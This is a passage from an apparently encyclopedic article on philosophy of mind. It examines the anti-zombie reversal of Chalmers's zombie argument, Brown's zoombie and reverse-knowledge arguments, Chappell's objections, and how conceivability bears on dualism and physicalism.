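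So if CP is true, zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be ideally conceivable, although both can be prima facie conceivable. Frankish thinks this should make us doubt CP, while Brown suspects that what we find conceivable reflects the theories we already hold.

### If physics describes only structure

The proof assumes that any two worlds where P is true are physical duplicates, including in the intrinsic nature of their particles. This is correct if we evaluate P by the secondary intensions of physical terms. But if physical terms also have primary intensions, as Chalmers thinks, P's primary intension can be true in worlds that share our world's structure but differ in the intrinsic nature of their particles.

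Suppose that in one such world the property that plays the role of mass gives rise to experience when matter forms a brain, and that in another world a different property plays this role and gives rise to no experience. P is true in both worlds if we take them as actual. T can also be true in both, because neither world contains a duplicate of the other. Q is true in only one. It is therefore 1-possible that P, T and Q are all true, and also 1-possible that P and T are true and Q is false, and these two claims don't contradict each other.

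The proof therefore shows that zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be 2-possible. Only if physical terms have a single intension does it also show that they cannot both be 1-possible. Cortesi distinguishes four versions of the zombie argument, depending on whether physical terms and terms for experiences each have one intension or two. He says that defenders of anti-zombies need to match all four. In the two versions where physical terms have two intensions, the clash arises only at 2-possibility.

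Chalmers could accept anti-zombies of a certain kind. He thinks it is coherent to suppose that the intrinsic properties of matter give rise to consciousness. By CP, there is a possible world with our structure in which they do. If those intrinsic properties count as physical, the inhabitants of that world have only physical properties and are conscious as we are. He can accept that both they and zombies are possible, because zombies would have the same structure but a different intrinsic nature.

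Frankish, however, claims that his anti-zombie argument has no loophole for Russellian monists, because it shows that the structure of our world is enough for consciousness, whatever the intrinsic nature of the things that have that structure.

Whether he is right depends on what we conceive of. We might conceive of a world with the same structure as ours in which consciousness depends partly on intrinsic nature. If such a world is possible, it does not follow that our physics is enough for consciousness, because our particles may have a different intrinsic nature. For example, simple experiences might play the role of mass in that world, while in ours the same kind of experiences exist alongside physical things and play no physical role, in which case dualism would be true of our world. On this reading, the anti-zombie argument needs the same kind of exception as the zombie argument, and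 Brown's premise 3 should be revised as Chalmers revised his. It should say that if P, T and Q are jointly 1-possible, then either they are jointly 2-possible or the intrinsic nature of matter affects whether there is consciousness.

We might instead conceive of a world in which consciousness depends on structure alone. If that is possible, Frankish is right and the loophole closes. But premise 1 then becomes much more demanding, because it requires us to conceive that consciousness is nothing more than a pattern of arrangement and change. Chalmers finds this idea the least credible, and many physicalists who think experiences are brain states would not want to commit to it either.

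### A necessary god and a necessary physicalism

Peter Marton in 1998 and Scott Sturgeon in 2000 had already turned the reasoning against dualists in a different way. They asked whether we can conceive of physicalism itself, including its claim about necessity. Frankish sets out an argument of this kind, adapted from Chalmers:

1. It is conceivable that "if P, then Q" is necessary.
2. If this is conceivable, then it is possible that "if P, then Q" is necessary.
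3. If it is possible that "if P, then Q" is necessary, then it is necessary.
4. If "if P, then Q" is necessary, then consciousness is physical.
5. Therefore, consciousness is physical.

Premise 3 uses the rule that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. This rule comes from S5, the system of logic that most philosophers use for metaphysical possibility. In S5, the same worlds are possible from the standpoint of every world, and a necessary truth is true in all of them. So if a statement is necessary from the standpoint of one possible world, it is true in every world, and therefore necessary from the standpoint of ours.

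The argument is easy to reverse, as Feng shows. We can start instead from the premise that it is conceivable that "if P, then Q" is not necessary. CP implies that this is possible, and S5 implies that whatever is possibly not necessary is not necessary. If we accept both this premise and the original one, CP yields a contradiction.

The model for this reasoning is an old argument for the existence of God, which Spencer explains in *Conceivability and Possibility*. Suppose that if God exists, he exists necessarily. Then if it is possible that God exists, it is possible that he necessarily exists, and by the S5 rule he does exist. Yablo (1998), in *Textbook Kripkeanism & the Open Texture of Concepts*, uses a god of this kind against CP. Charles Hartshorne conceived of God as a being whose essence includes existence, so that he exists either in every possible world or in none. Yablo says that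 we can easily conceive of this God, and also of there being no such God, or nothing at all. If conceivability guaranteed possibility, God would exist in some worlds and not in others, which contradicts Hartshorne's description.

Feng objects that Yablo shows at most that both hypotheses are prima facie conceivable, and CP concerns ideal conceivability.

Chalmers denies that a necessary god is ideally conceivable. It is fairly easy to conceive of an all-powerful, all-knowing being. But to conceive that this being exists necessarily, we must conceive that it exists in every possible world, even though a world without it is conceivable. We would then be conceiving that some conceivable world is not possible, and so that CP is false. If CP's falsity were ideally conceivable, CP would imply that CP could be false. Since CP is presumably necessary if true, CP would then be false. Chalmers thinks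 CP can be known a priori, so he concludes that neither its falsity nor the necessary god is ideally conceivable.

Chalmers treats physicalism in the same way. If CP is a priori and zombies are conceivable, then a priori reasoning shows that "if P, then Q" is not necessary, so its necessity is not ideally conceivable. He grants that physicalism may be prima facie conceivable. He notes that many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process, but he does not think either side should use what it can or cannot imagine as a premise.

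This reply works only if zombies are conceivable. If they are not, conceiving of physicalism as necessary does not amount to conceiving that CP is false, because CP would not imply that a zombie world is possible. Someone who thinks that ideal reasoning would reveal a contradiction in the idea of a zombie can therefore accept both CP and the necessity of "if P, then Q".

In his reply to Yablo and others, Chalmers also considers a fallback, which is to restrict CP to claims that are not about what is possible or necessary. CP would then apply to the claim that a world contains our physics and no experience, but not to the claim that a god exists necessarily or that P necessitates Q. The restriction would defeat the arguments of Marton, Sturgeon and Yablo without affecting the zombie argument. Chalmers calls it defensible, though he prefers to keep CP in its stronger form.

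### Identity instead of necessity

Frankish and Brown agree that the S5 version is weak, and they say their own arguments do not require anyone to conceive of a necessity. Frankish asks us to conceive of a world where experiences are not additional to physical states, for example because the two are identical. It follows that the physical states necessitate the experiences, but we do not have to conceive of that necessity.

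Feng nevertheless treats Frankish's and Brown's arguments as further cases of the S5 version, and Frankish's wording gives this some support. Frankish defines a physical property as one that is either microphysical or metaphysically necessitated by microphysical properties. Saying that a world has no non-physical properties then means that its microphysical facts necessitate everything else in it, which is a claim about necessity. His example of identity avoids this problem, but only with the right kind of identity. He mentions token identity, which holds between particular items. If the items are events, this is too weak, because a dualist can say that a single brain event has both a physical property and a non-physical one. The experiential properties themselves, or their particular instances, have to be physical.

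Brown sees that T might introduce a necessity. T could be read as the claim that P necessitates every positive truth, and Brown accepts that his premise 1 would then require us to conceive of a necessity, just as the S5 version does. He considers saying instead that P includes all the fundamental truths, but he expects the same problem to return when we explain what "fundamental" means. So he proposes a third reading, on which T is the claim that everything that exists is identical to some physical property, possibly a very complicated combination of simpler ones.

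On this reading, if P, T and Q are all true in a world, then the painful quality of a toothache there is identical to some physical property. Nothing has yet been said about other worlds. To reach them, Brown uses Kripke's proof that identities are necessary:

1. If x is identical to y, then whatever is true of x is true of y.
2. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so it is true of x that it is necessarily identical to x.
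3. So if x is identical to y, it is also true of y that it is necessarily identical to x.
4. Therefore, if x is identical to y, they are necessarily identical.

In the anti-zombie world, the painful quality is identical to a physical property, and by Kripke's proof it is identical to that property in every possible world. Our world is a microphysical duplicate of the anti-zombie world, so it also has the physical property and therefore the painful quality. The same holds for every other world where P is true, so "if P, then Q" is necessary. This last stage again assumes that the two worlds have the same intrinsic nature as well as the same structure.

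Brown thinks we can conceive of an identity without conceiving of its necessity, because the necessity of identity is a substantial philosophical thesis. Some philosophers reject step 2, for instance because they doubt that we understand what it is for things in different worlds to be identical, but they can still understand identity claims about things in our own world. Similarly, Brown says, we can imagine finding out that consciousness is physical, and only afterwards become convinced that it had to be.

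This answers Chalmers's fallback, because CP still applies to Brown's premise 1 even if it applies only to claims that do not mention possibility or necessity. But it does not answer Chalmers's main reply. A perfect reasoner would know Kripke's proof, and could deduce from P, T and Q that "if P, then Q" is necessary. If it is a priori that this conclusion is false, then it is also a priori that P, T and Q cannot all be true. So Chalmers can still argue from the conceivability of zombies to the inconceivability of anti-zombies. Frankish answers that the same reasoning works in the other direction. If CP is a priori and anti-zombies are conceivable, then zombies are impossible, and a perfect reasoner could find this out without observation.

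### Does "that is all" conceal a claim about possibility?

Brown reads T differently from Chalmers and Jackson, who define it by comparing our world with every other possible world where P is true. Since we have experiences, their T is false if any possible world has our physics but no experience. Anyone who conceives that P, their T and Q are all true is therefore already conceiving that a bare zombie world is impossible. So under their definition the minimality clause does contain a hidden modal claim, and if Brown's premise 1 uses that definition, it faces the same objection as the S5 version.

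Chalmers sometimes includes T in the zombie argument too, and then he also has to apply CP to a modal claim. But he can leave T out by making Q a positive truth, whereas Frankish and Brown cannot leave it out. Without T, Brown's premise 1 means only that P and Q could both be true, which dualists already accept because they think both are true in our world. Frankish says that the two arguments are similar in this respect, since one involves conceiving of the absence of experience and the other of the absence of anything non-physical. But experience is one particular thing, whereas "anything non-physical" covers everything that P doesn't settle, and it is hard to explain what that means without mentioning necessity.

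One could try to define T by reference to the parts of a single world. A world would be minimal if P were true of no smaller part of it. This definition doesn't refer to other worlds, and it excludes angels and ghosts. However, it may not exclude the non-physical properties of ordinary brains that many dualists believe in. A property of a brain is not obviously a part of the world that we could set aside while keeping the brain.

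Brown's reading in terms of identity is therefore the best one for his purposes, but many physicalists do not think that experiences are identical to physical properties. Functionalists, for example, often say that pain is a role that different physical states could play in different creatures. The anti-zombies that Brown needs belong to a world where a stricter kind of physicalism is true. He needs only one such world to refute dualism, so this does not make his argument invalid. But his premise 1 requires that it be coherent for experiences to be identical to physical properties, and someone could doubt this while finding other kinds of physicalism coherent.

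### Dualists who think that experiences have physical effects

A different objection, from Robert Kirk, is that Frankish's argument seems to assume causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Interactionist dualists deny this, because they think a non-physical pain can help make someone pull a hand away from a stove. If they are right, a purely physical world with our laws and initial conditions would soon start to differ from ours, because it would have no non-physical pains to affect what people do. It seems to follow that no world could be a bare physical duplicate of ours throughout its history.

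John Perry had made a similar objection to zombies, which also have to behave like us without our experiences. Sepetyi (2019), in *Why phenomenal zombies are conceivable whereas anti-zombies are not*, points out that only an interactionist can use this objection to argue that zombies are incoherent, since a physicalist does not believe that anything non-physical affects the brain. Chalmers replies to Perry that an interactionist can still conceive of zombies, because either there would be gaps in the causes of their behaviour or something else would fill those gaps, and neither idea is obviously incoherent.

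The same answer seems available for anti-zombies. If we can conceive of a world in which hands move away from stoves without a sufficient cause, we can try to add that the people in it feel pain and that their pain is physical. But their pain would not supply what the cause lacks, since the physical states of that world are not sufficient to move the hands. Pain would then do less in their world than interactionists think it does in ours.

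Frankish instead describes versions of both arguments that do not assume that our world is closed. He admits that assuming closure is arguably a worse fault in an argument against dualism than in an argument for it, since an argument against dualism is meant to refute interactionists, among others.

An interactionist can argue against physicalism without contradiction by starting from a closed world, which looks like ours and contains the same experiences, but in which physical substitutes do whatever non-physical causes may do in ours. Experiences in the closed world may still be non-physical, provided that they have no physical effects. We can conceive of physical duplicates of its inhabitants that have no experience. If such duplicates are possible, the physics of the closed world does not guarantee consciousness, so consciousness is not physical there. Physicalists believe that the closed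 world is our own, so they have to accept that consciousness is not physical here either.

We can also conceive of bare physical duplicates of the closed world's inhabitants that have the same experiences as the originals. If these duplicates are possible, the physics of the closed world guarantees consciousness, so consciousness is physical there. This contradicts the conclusion of the repaired zombie argument. Frankish says that interactionists must either refute the repaired anti-zombie argument or stop using the repaired zombie argument.

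If sound, the repaired zombie argument would refute physicalism whether or not our world is closed, because a physicalist has to say that it is. The repaired anti-zombie argument, if sound, would refute only those dualists who accept closure and think that experiences have no physical effects. An interactionist could accept its conclusion about the closed world and deny that we live there. To get from that conclusion to physicalism about our world, Frankish also needs the premise that our world is closed, and he cannot establish this by showing that anti-zombies are conceivable.

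## Brown's two other reversals: non-physical duplicates and the knowledge argument

An anti-zombie has only our physical properties and our experiences. Brown also imagines what he calls a zoombie, a creature that duplicates one of us in every non-physical respect but has no experience. In *Deprioritizing the a Priori Arguments Against Physicalism*, where he discusses a draft of his 2010 paper, Brown says he can conceive of a place that contains all the non-physical properties he in fact has, but no consciousness. He thinks that if such a place is possible, consciousness is not one of those properties.

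Let N be the complete truth about the non-physical features of our world. The argument then copies the zombie argument, with N in place of P:

1. It is conceivable that N is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, then it is possible.
3. If it is possible, then consciousness is not non-physical, and dualism is false.
4. Therefore, dualism is false.

If this argument and the zombie argument were both sound, consciousness would be neither physical nor non-physical, which is absurd. Brown agrees that the zoombie argument is a bad argument for physicalism, but he thinks the zombie argument is bad in the same way.

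### Chappell's dilemma

Richard Chappell, then a graduate student at Princeton, defended the zombie argument on his blog and debated it there with Brown. Chappell's *Zombie Review* (2008) contains a short objection to the zoombie argument, and he develops the objection in *Understanding (Zombie) Conceivability Arguments* (2009). Physicalists and dualists disagree about what N contains, and he argues that the zoombie argument fails on either view.

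Physicalists presumably think that N is empty, because nothing is non-physical. "N is true and Q is false" then means only that Q is false. Q certainly could have been false, since there could have been nothing but rocks, but no dualist denies this. So premise 3 is false.

Dualists think that N includes the facts about experience, including Q. "N is true and Q is false" then implies that Q is both true and false, which nobody can coherently conceive. So premise 1 is false.

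N might instead contain only non-physical facts other than Q. Chappell's earlier version of the objection covers this case, because he points out that dualists never said other non-physical facts are enough for consciousness. Suppose, for example, that N contains only the laws that connect brain states with experiences. A world with those laws but no brains would have no experiences, as a dualist would expect.

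The zoombie argument might still trouble a dualist who thinks experience follows from something more basic that we can describe without mentioning experience, such as the nature of a soul. We could then reasonably ask whether such a soul might have no experiences. But the dualists in this debate usually treat experience itself as basic, so they have no such description.

### Who supplies the description

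Chappell thinks the zombie argument avoids the dilemma because of how we fill in P. He thinks we should ask physicalists for the sentences that they think describe the basic facts completely, rather than conceive of a world "physically just like ours", since people disagree about what counts as physical. Physicalists will supply a long microphysical description that does not mention experience, and dualists will agree that it is true. We then choose a claim about experience that both sides accept, such as that Brown is consciously experiencing blue, and ask whether the description could be true while that claim is false.

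Someone could insist on including experiences in the description as further basic physical facts. The zombie argument would not work against this person, because "P is true and Q is false" would be a contradiction. But Chappell says that such a person disagrees with dualists only about the word "physical".

The zoombie argument fails against dualists for the same reason. A conceivability argument of this kind is meant to show that an opponent's list of basic facts leaves out something true. It cannot succeed if the supposedly missing item is already on the list, and dualists include experience on theirs.

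Brown replies that N is the complete list of actual non-physical properties, so if experiences are not on it, our experiences are physical. This is correct, but dualists think experiences are on the list. To conceive of the complete list without them, we have to suppose that our experiences are physical. The anti-zombie argument begins with the same supposition, in a clearer form.

Brown also asks what about non-physical properties forces us to include experiences among them, and what experiences have in common with other non-physical things, such as numbers. Chappell answers that they need not have anything in common. He claims only that a list of basic facts has to mention experiences, and he does not mind if someone calls them physical.

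### Does the zombie argument have the same fault?

Brown first tried to show this by saying that physicalists like him do not accept the description of a zombie world either, since they deny that P could be true without Q. Chappell replied that Brown was confusing two kinds of disagreement. Both sides can agree on which sentence they are discussing and still disagree about whether it is conceivable. Brown conceded that he had confused them.

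He then put the charge differently. Suppose a conscious experience of blue is activity in V4, a brain area involved in colour vision. A physicalist who believes this will want to replace "conscious experience of blue" with "activity in V4". "P is true and Q is false" will then imply that there both is and is not activity in V4. If the dualist does not allow the replacement, Brown accepts that the sentence is conceivable but says it no longer threatens physicalism.

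He compares this with Superman. We can conceive of all the facts about Clark Kent without the facts about Superman if we think of the two descriptions as applying to different people, but this does not show that they are different people. Brown thinks that the zombie argument works only if we have already agreed that brain activity and experience are different properties, and that a physicalist should never agree to that.

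Chappell answers that P and Q stand for sentences, not for whatever makes the sentences true. To state the argument, we need only accept that the language of physics differs from the language we use for experiences, and physicalists accept this too. For example, he thinks that the microphysical facts settle whether there are tables. He can still ask whether the sentence "P is true and there are no tables" is conceivable, without assuming that tables are something in addition to particles. He concludes that the sentence is not conceivable.

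Chappell is right. If we had to replace every expression with the physicalist's account of what it refers to, nobody could state an argument against an identity. For example, a detective who suspects that the butler is not the murderer would have to replace "the murderer" with "the butler", and so suggest that the butler is not the butler.

In *The Problem of Zombie Minds*, Brown again raises the charge of stipulation. He asks how we know that the creatures we imagine have no experience, since from the outside they look and talk just like us. He thinks that if we simply stipulate that they are not conscious, we have built the claim that consciousness is not physical into our concept of it. Chalmers replied in the comments that we can imagine things we could never know, such as that something is true and nobody knows it. The table example is also a reply to Brown. We can stipulate that a world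 has our particles and no tables, and then discover that the stipulation makes no sense. So stipulating that zombies have no experience does not settle whether they are conceivable.

### Pain that does not hurt

The Superman comparison supports a better objection, but to a different step of the zombie argument. Brown says that the primary and secondary intensions of sentences about experience differ. If so, a physicalist can reject the premise Chalmers uses to move from 1-possibility to 2-possibility.

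Chappell replies that we can always change the words. If "pain" has two intensions, we can talk about painful feelings instead. He says that some truths about experience undeniably have a single intension, but he needs to argue for this, since Brown had just denied it.

Brown denies it because of pain asymbolia. People with this condition can tell what kind of pain they have and how strong it is, but they do not find it unpleasant. Brown says in a 3:AM interview, *shombies vs zombies*, that they may even smile when someone pricks or burns them. He concludes that pain can occur without being painful. People who think they are conceiving of zombies may therefore be conceiving only of C-fibre firing without one of its contingent properties.

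When Brown discussed this idea in connection with his draft, a reader suggested that the zombie argument could use unpleasantness instead of pain. Brown replied that "unpleasantness" has a single intension, but that its identity with some brain state would be a priori, though nobody can see this yet.

This reply helps Chappell, because it grants that "unpleasant" has a single intension, so Brown can no longer rely on the comparison with Superman. Let Q be the truth that someone is feeling something unpleasant. Brown now has to say that a perfect reasoner could deduce Q from P. He may be right, but then he is rejecting the first premise of the zombie argument and hasn't shown a flaw in how Chappell states the argument.

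### Why anti-zombies escape the objection

During the exchange, Brown pointed out that Chappell could not make the same complaint about anti-zombies. Chappell's replies do not address this, and Brown seems to be right. The anti-zombie argument concerns whether P, T and Q could all be true. The physicalist supplies P, the dualist accepts it, and both accept Q. The argument does not use N, so we don't have to decide what is on the list of non-physical facts. P does not include Q, and "P, T and Q are all true" is not an obvious contradiction.

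It is not trivially harmless to dualists either, because they think that T is false of our world.

However, Chappell's demand for clear terms affects how we should state T. Brown reads T in terms of identity with physical properties, but "physical" is the kind of word Chappell wants to avoid. If basic experiences could count as physical properties, a dualist could accept that anti-zombies are possible and merely use the word differently. To prevent this, Brown should say that everything is identical to a property mentioned in P, or to some combination of such properties. That supposition is clear enough to discuss, though a dualist can still argue that it is incoherent.

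In *The Conceivability of Shombies*, Brown says that both anti-zombies and zoombies seem conceivable to him, and he uses both to argue that seeming conceivable is not enough. Of the two, only anti-zombies are a real rival to zombies, because anti-zombies and zombies cannot both be possible, at least when our physical terms have a single intension. If N leaves out Q, zoombies and zombies can both be possible, and a dualist can accept both. If N includes Q, zoombies are incoherent.

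Brown told 3:AM that his argument with Chappell led him to the idea of anti-zombies, and that he only later discovered that Frankish, Balog, Gualtiero Piccinini and others had already thought of it.

### What Mary learns

Brown's other reversal concerns the knowledge argument, which Frank Jackson put forward in 1982 and 1986. Jackson imagines a brilliant scientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has never seen colours. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned everything that physics, chemistry and neurophysiology could tell her about colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees a red tomato. Jackson thinks it is obvious that she learns something, namely what it is like to see red. He argues:

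1. Before leaving the room, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people's colour experiences.
2. She does not know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something when she leaves.
3. Therefore, there are truths about these experiences that physicalists leave out.

The knowledge argument depends on a claim similar to the one in the zombie argument. In *A Priori Physicalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Kıymaz (2020) stresses that Jackson is asking whether Mary could deduce what seeing red is like from what she already knows, not whether she could imagine red. Some physicalists, including Paul Churchland and Daniel Dennett, think she could deduce this. Dennett suggests that a description of what seeing red is like might take ten billion words, and that our intuitions about what Mary could learn from it are worthless because none of us could take it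 in.

The argument faces the same worry about begging the question that Brown raised against Chappell. If physicalism is true, facts about what it is like to see red are physical facts, so someone who knew all the physical facts would know them too. Martine Nida-Rümelin avoids this problem by saying that Mary has all the knowledge expressible in physical terms. The premise is then about a vocabulary and leaves open which facts are physical, as in Chappell's answer to Brown. Kıymaz argues that the premise does not beg the question, because Jackson infers that this knowledge is incomplete from the claim that Mary learns something. The dispute is then about whether she would learn anything, which physicalists like Dennett deny.

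Jackson himself later retracted the argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* records.

### Brown's reversal and what it adds

Brown published a "reverse-knowledge" argument in 2010 alongside his reversal of the zombie argument. He says the premises of the reversed arguments are just as plausible as those of the originals. He also says the original and reversed scenarios cannot all be ideally conceivable. In his view, the original arguments persuade only people who already assume that experiences are non-physical.

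In the interview with 3:AM, Brown is also sympathetic to the view that Mary could know what it is like to see red without leaving her room. He discusses Pete Mandik's Swamp Mary example, in which Mary leaves the room and sees red, and an exact duplicate of her then springs into existence and falls into a deep sleep. The duplicate knows what it is like to see red, although she has never seen it. Mandik challenges physicalists to explain why Mary could not have had the same knowledge in her room.

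Brown has some reservations about this argument, and it does not answer Jackson. If the duplicate really knows what red is like, then a person can know this without having seen red. But the duplicate did not deduce it. She knows it because her brain is a copy of the brain of someone who had seen red. Kıymaz accuses several of Jackson's critics of a similar confusion between showing that Mary could somehow come to know what red is like and showing that she could deduce it.

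If Mary could deduce what red is like, Jackson's second premise would be false. But we cannot establish that she could just by conceiving of her success. We can easily picture her looking at the tomato and saying that it is just as she expected, but she could be wrong, like the professor who announces that pi is a fraction. Whether one truth follows a priori from others does not vary between possible worlds, so an argument from the mere conceivability of her success would resemble the S5 argument for physicalism, and a dualist could reverse it by conceiving of her failure. Picturing Mary's surprise does not prove that she couldn't have deduced what red is like, either.

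The anti-zombie argument also makes much of this unnecessary because, if sound, it shows that P necessitates Q. If physical terms have a single intension, CP then implies that a perfect reasoner could deduce Q from P. Brown can therefore reach this conclusion without Mary, so her case gives him no independent evidence against dualism.

The Mary case may even make Brown's task harder. In the discussion of *Zombie Review*, Chappell says that a perfect reasoner starts with a full grasp of all the relevant concepts, including the concept of how red looks. Mary lacks this concept, and she may not be able to get it from physics. So she could fail even if a reasoner who had the concept could deduce from P exactly who is seeing red and when. A physicalist who accepts CP needs only that reasoner to succeed, and can still expect Mary to be surprised by the tomato.

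## What follows if both arguments look equally good

Anti-zombies are therefore the main threat to the zombie argument. Someone who finds both arguments equally convincing may be tempted to accept three claims, which Frankish lists:

1. CP is true.
2. Zombies are ideally conceivable.
3. Anti-zombies are ideally conceivable.

The two arguments rely on three claims: zombies are conceivable, anti-zombies are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible. Together, these claims imply that zombies and anti-zombies are both possible, which is a contradiction if physical terms have a single intension. Any two of the claims are consistent, so logic alone does not show which one is false.

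In the comments on *The Conceivability of Shombies*, Piccinini mentions that both kinds of world could exist under a non-standard logic of possibility. If the range of possible worlds depends on the world we start from, a zombie world and an anti-zombie world could each be possible from ours but not from each other. S5 excludes this, so anyone who accepts S5 has to give up one of the three claims.

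A dualist who accepts only CP+, the version about positive conceivability, has difficulty allowing that anti-zombies are negatively conceivable, even though CP+ does not imply that they are then possible. Brown describes the difficulty in *Shombies and Illuminati*, his account of a discussion with Balog. Suppose a perfect reasoner could know a priori that CP+ is true and that zombies are positively conceivable. She could deduce that zombies are possible, and therefore that anti-zombies are not. That would rule out anti-zombies a priori, so they would not even be negatively conceivable. If they are negatively conceivable, the CP+ version of the zombie argument has a premise that is false or that nobody can know a priori.

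### Who gives up which claim

Type-A, type-B and type-C physicalists differ in what they say about zombies. Brown distinguishes three kinds of dualist by what they say about anti-zombies. A type-A dualist denies that anti-zombies are conceivable. A type-B dualist grants that they are ideally conceivable but denies that they are possible. A type-C dualist says that they seem conceivable now but would not if we knew or reasoned more. Cortesi uses the same classification, which gives this map:

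| | CP | Zombies ideally conceivable | Anti-zombies ideally conceivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-A physicalist | Can accept | Rejects | Accepts |
| Type-B physicalist | Rejects | Accepts | Can accept |
| Type-C physicalist | Can accept | Rejects, but grants that they seem so | Accepts |
| Type-A dualist | Can accept | Accepts | Rejects |
| Type-B dualist | Rejects | Can accept | Accepts |
| Type-C dualist | Can accept | Accepts | Rejects, but grants that they seem so |

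Type-B physicalists lose nothing, because they already reject CP to escape the zombie argument. Yetter-Chappell, in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, counts most physicalists as type B.

Type-B dualists face more problems. Without CP, they can no longer use the zombie argument, so they need another reason to be dualists. They also have to say that a situation in which our physics is all there is and we are conscious is impossible, even though it is coherent and correctly described. If the terms have single intensions, this is the kind of strong necessity that Chalmers objects to in physicalism.

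Brown thinks type-A dualism is clearly unattractive because it amounts to defining experience as non-physical. Balog argues that nothing in our grasp of experiences tells us whether they are physical. Frankish allows that philosophers may have a concept of experience that excludes anything physical, but says that physicalists instead use "experience" to mean whatever we refer to when we talk about what our experiences are like, which could turn out to be physical. But instead of relying on a definition, a type-A dualist could argue, as Chalmers does, that no description of structure and change ever implies an experience.

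Chalmers is hard to place. He keeps CP and the conceivability of zombies, so he has to reject anti-zombies, except those whose consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of matter. Since he grants that physicalism may be prima facie conceivable, he is closer to type C than to type A. But he thinks we can already rule it out by reasoning, whereas the type-C dualists Cortesi describes are waiting for science to do so.

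### Frankish's two conditions

Frankish thinks the natural response is to reject CP, which makes both arguments unsound. He adds that saving the zombie argument, which seemed to need only CP and the coherence of zombies, now also requires showing that anti-zombies are incoherent. He quotes Chalmers's own remark that the burden of proof lies on those who call a description impossible.

They need grounds for thinking that anti-zombies are inconceivable, and Frankish sets two conditions on these grounds:

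- **(a)** They must be independent of the claim that zombies are conceivable.
- **(b)** They must not be enough by themselves to refute physicalism.

Chalmers argues that since zombies are conceivable, anti-zombies are not. Condition (a) excludes this argument, which physicalists can reverse. It also excludes the knowledge argument, whose key premise Frankish thinks amounts to the claim that zombies are negatively conceivable.

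Frankish's reason for condition (b) is that the zombie argument would otherwise be redundant:

1. The premises of the zombie argument imply that anti-zombies are inconceivable.
2. So we should be no more confident in those premises than we are that anti-zombies are inconceivable.
3. Suppose our only reason to think that anti-zombies are inconceivable is a separate argument for dualism.
4. Our confidence in the zombie argument then depends on that separate argument.
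5. But the separate argument already supports dualism without any help, so the zombie argument adds nothing.

He gives an example of an argument that fails this condition. A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience in terms of how it feels. Suppose that phenomenal concepts and the concepts of microphysics both refer directly, meaning that neither picks out its object through a property the object merely happens to have. Suppose also that whenever two such concepts refer to the same thing, we can know this a priori. We cannot know a priori that a phenomenal concept and a microphysical one refer to the same thing, so they do not. A world in which they did would be incoherent, and if anti-zombies need such a world, they are inconceivable. But the argument also shows, without relying on zombies, that our own experiences are not microphysical states, so anyone who accepts it can be a dualist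 without the zombie argument.

Frankish suspects that any other attempt would fail in a similar way, though he doesn't claim to have proved this about arguments nobody has yet produced. He concludes that the zombie argument is either unsound or redundant.

Condition (a) is also stricter than it looks. If two witnesses contradict each other, we can sometimes reject one's account because the other is more reliable, without separate evidence against it. Similarly, if we had much better evidence that zombies are conceivable than that anti-zombies are, we could reasonably infer that anti-zombies are inconceivable. So the condition is fair only if the evidence is about equally good on both sides, as Frankish thinks it is. He answers the objection that anti-zombies are harder to imagine by saying that difficulty is irrelevant. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were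 the same person than that they were different people, but we can conceive of both. This answers the objection about difficulty, but our impressions might still be more trustworthy in one case than in the other.

Physicalists who want to use the anti-zombie argument face the same two conditions in reverse. They need reasons for thinking zombies inconceivable that neither depend on anti-zombies nor already refute dualism. Frankish thinks they have better prospects than dualists. If experiences are functional states, meaning states defined by their causes and effects, then nothing could share all our functional states and lack experience, so zombies are impossible. Yet dualism could still be true, because something non-physical might play those causal roles. The anti-zombie argument could then show that something physical plays them. But Frankish points out that a functionalist hardly needs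 the argument. All the other functional states we know of seem to depend on physical things, so it is reasonable to expect experiences to do so too.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Frankish's argument concerns what implies what, but evidence can support a claim without implying it. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how such evidence might work.

Assume that CP is true, that it applies to negative conceivability, and that physical terms have a single intension. Let Q be the truth that a certain woman has a toothache at noon. Consider a world with our physics and nothing else. The woman's duplicate there is an anti-zombie if she has the toothache and a zombie if she does not.

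Exactly one of the two is ideally conceivable. If both were, CP would imply that both are possible, which they can't be. If neither were, a perfect reasoner could rule out a priori any world with our physics and nothing else, whether or not the woman in it had a toothache. But dualists and physicalists both think such a world is coherent.

Suppose we start with a credence of 0.5 in each. We then reflect, and both seem coherent to us. How much this tells us depends on how likely each was to seem coherent if it was, and if it was not:

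| | If zombies are the conceivable ones | If anti-zombies are the conceivable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that zombies seem coherent | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance that anti-zombies seem coherent | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chance that both seem coherent | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

The last row assumes that the two impressions are independent. Because we began with equal credences, our new credence in zombies should be 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.72), or about 0.47. Given CP, this is also our credence in dualism. The impression about zombies alone would have raised it to 0.53, but the impression about anti-zombies more than cancels that increase.

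Anti-zombies come out slightly ahead only because the example makes them less likely than zombies to seem coherent when they are not. If we swap the 0.7 and the 0.8, our credence in zombies rises to 0.53, and if the two numbers are equal, it stays at 0.5. Zombies would gain a clear advantage only if we were much more likely to notice when they were incoherent. If they had only a 0.2 chance of seeming coherent when they were not, and the other numbers stayed the same, our credence in them would be about 0.78.

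So the number of people who find a scenario coherent matters less than the number who would find it coherent even if it were incoherent. *Shombies and Illuminati* describes a discussion in which Chalmers objected that ordinary people strongly feel that zombies are conceivable before they learn any theory, whereas the corresponding feeling about anti-zombies may require a lot of theory. Brown replied that some of his students seem to find anti-zombies conceivable without any theory. He added that nobody would take seriously a critic who rejected the view that the Earth goes round the Sun on the grounds that one needs advanced physics to see how it could be true. Experiments could test who has which impression, but Chalmers would also need to show that people would be less inclined to find zombies coherent if zombies were incoherent.

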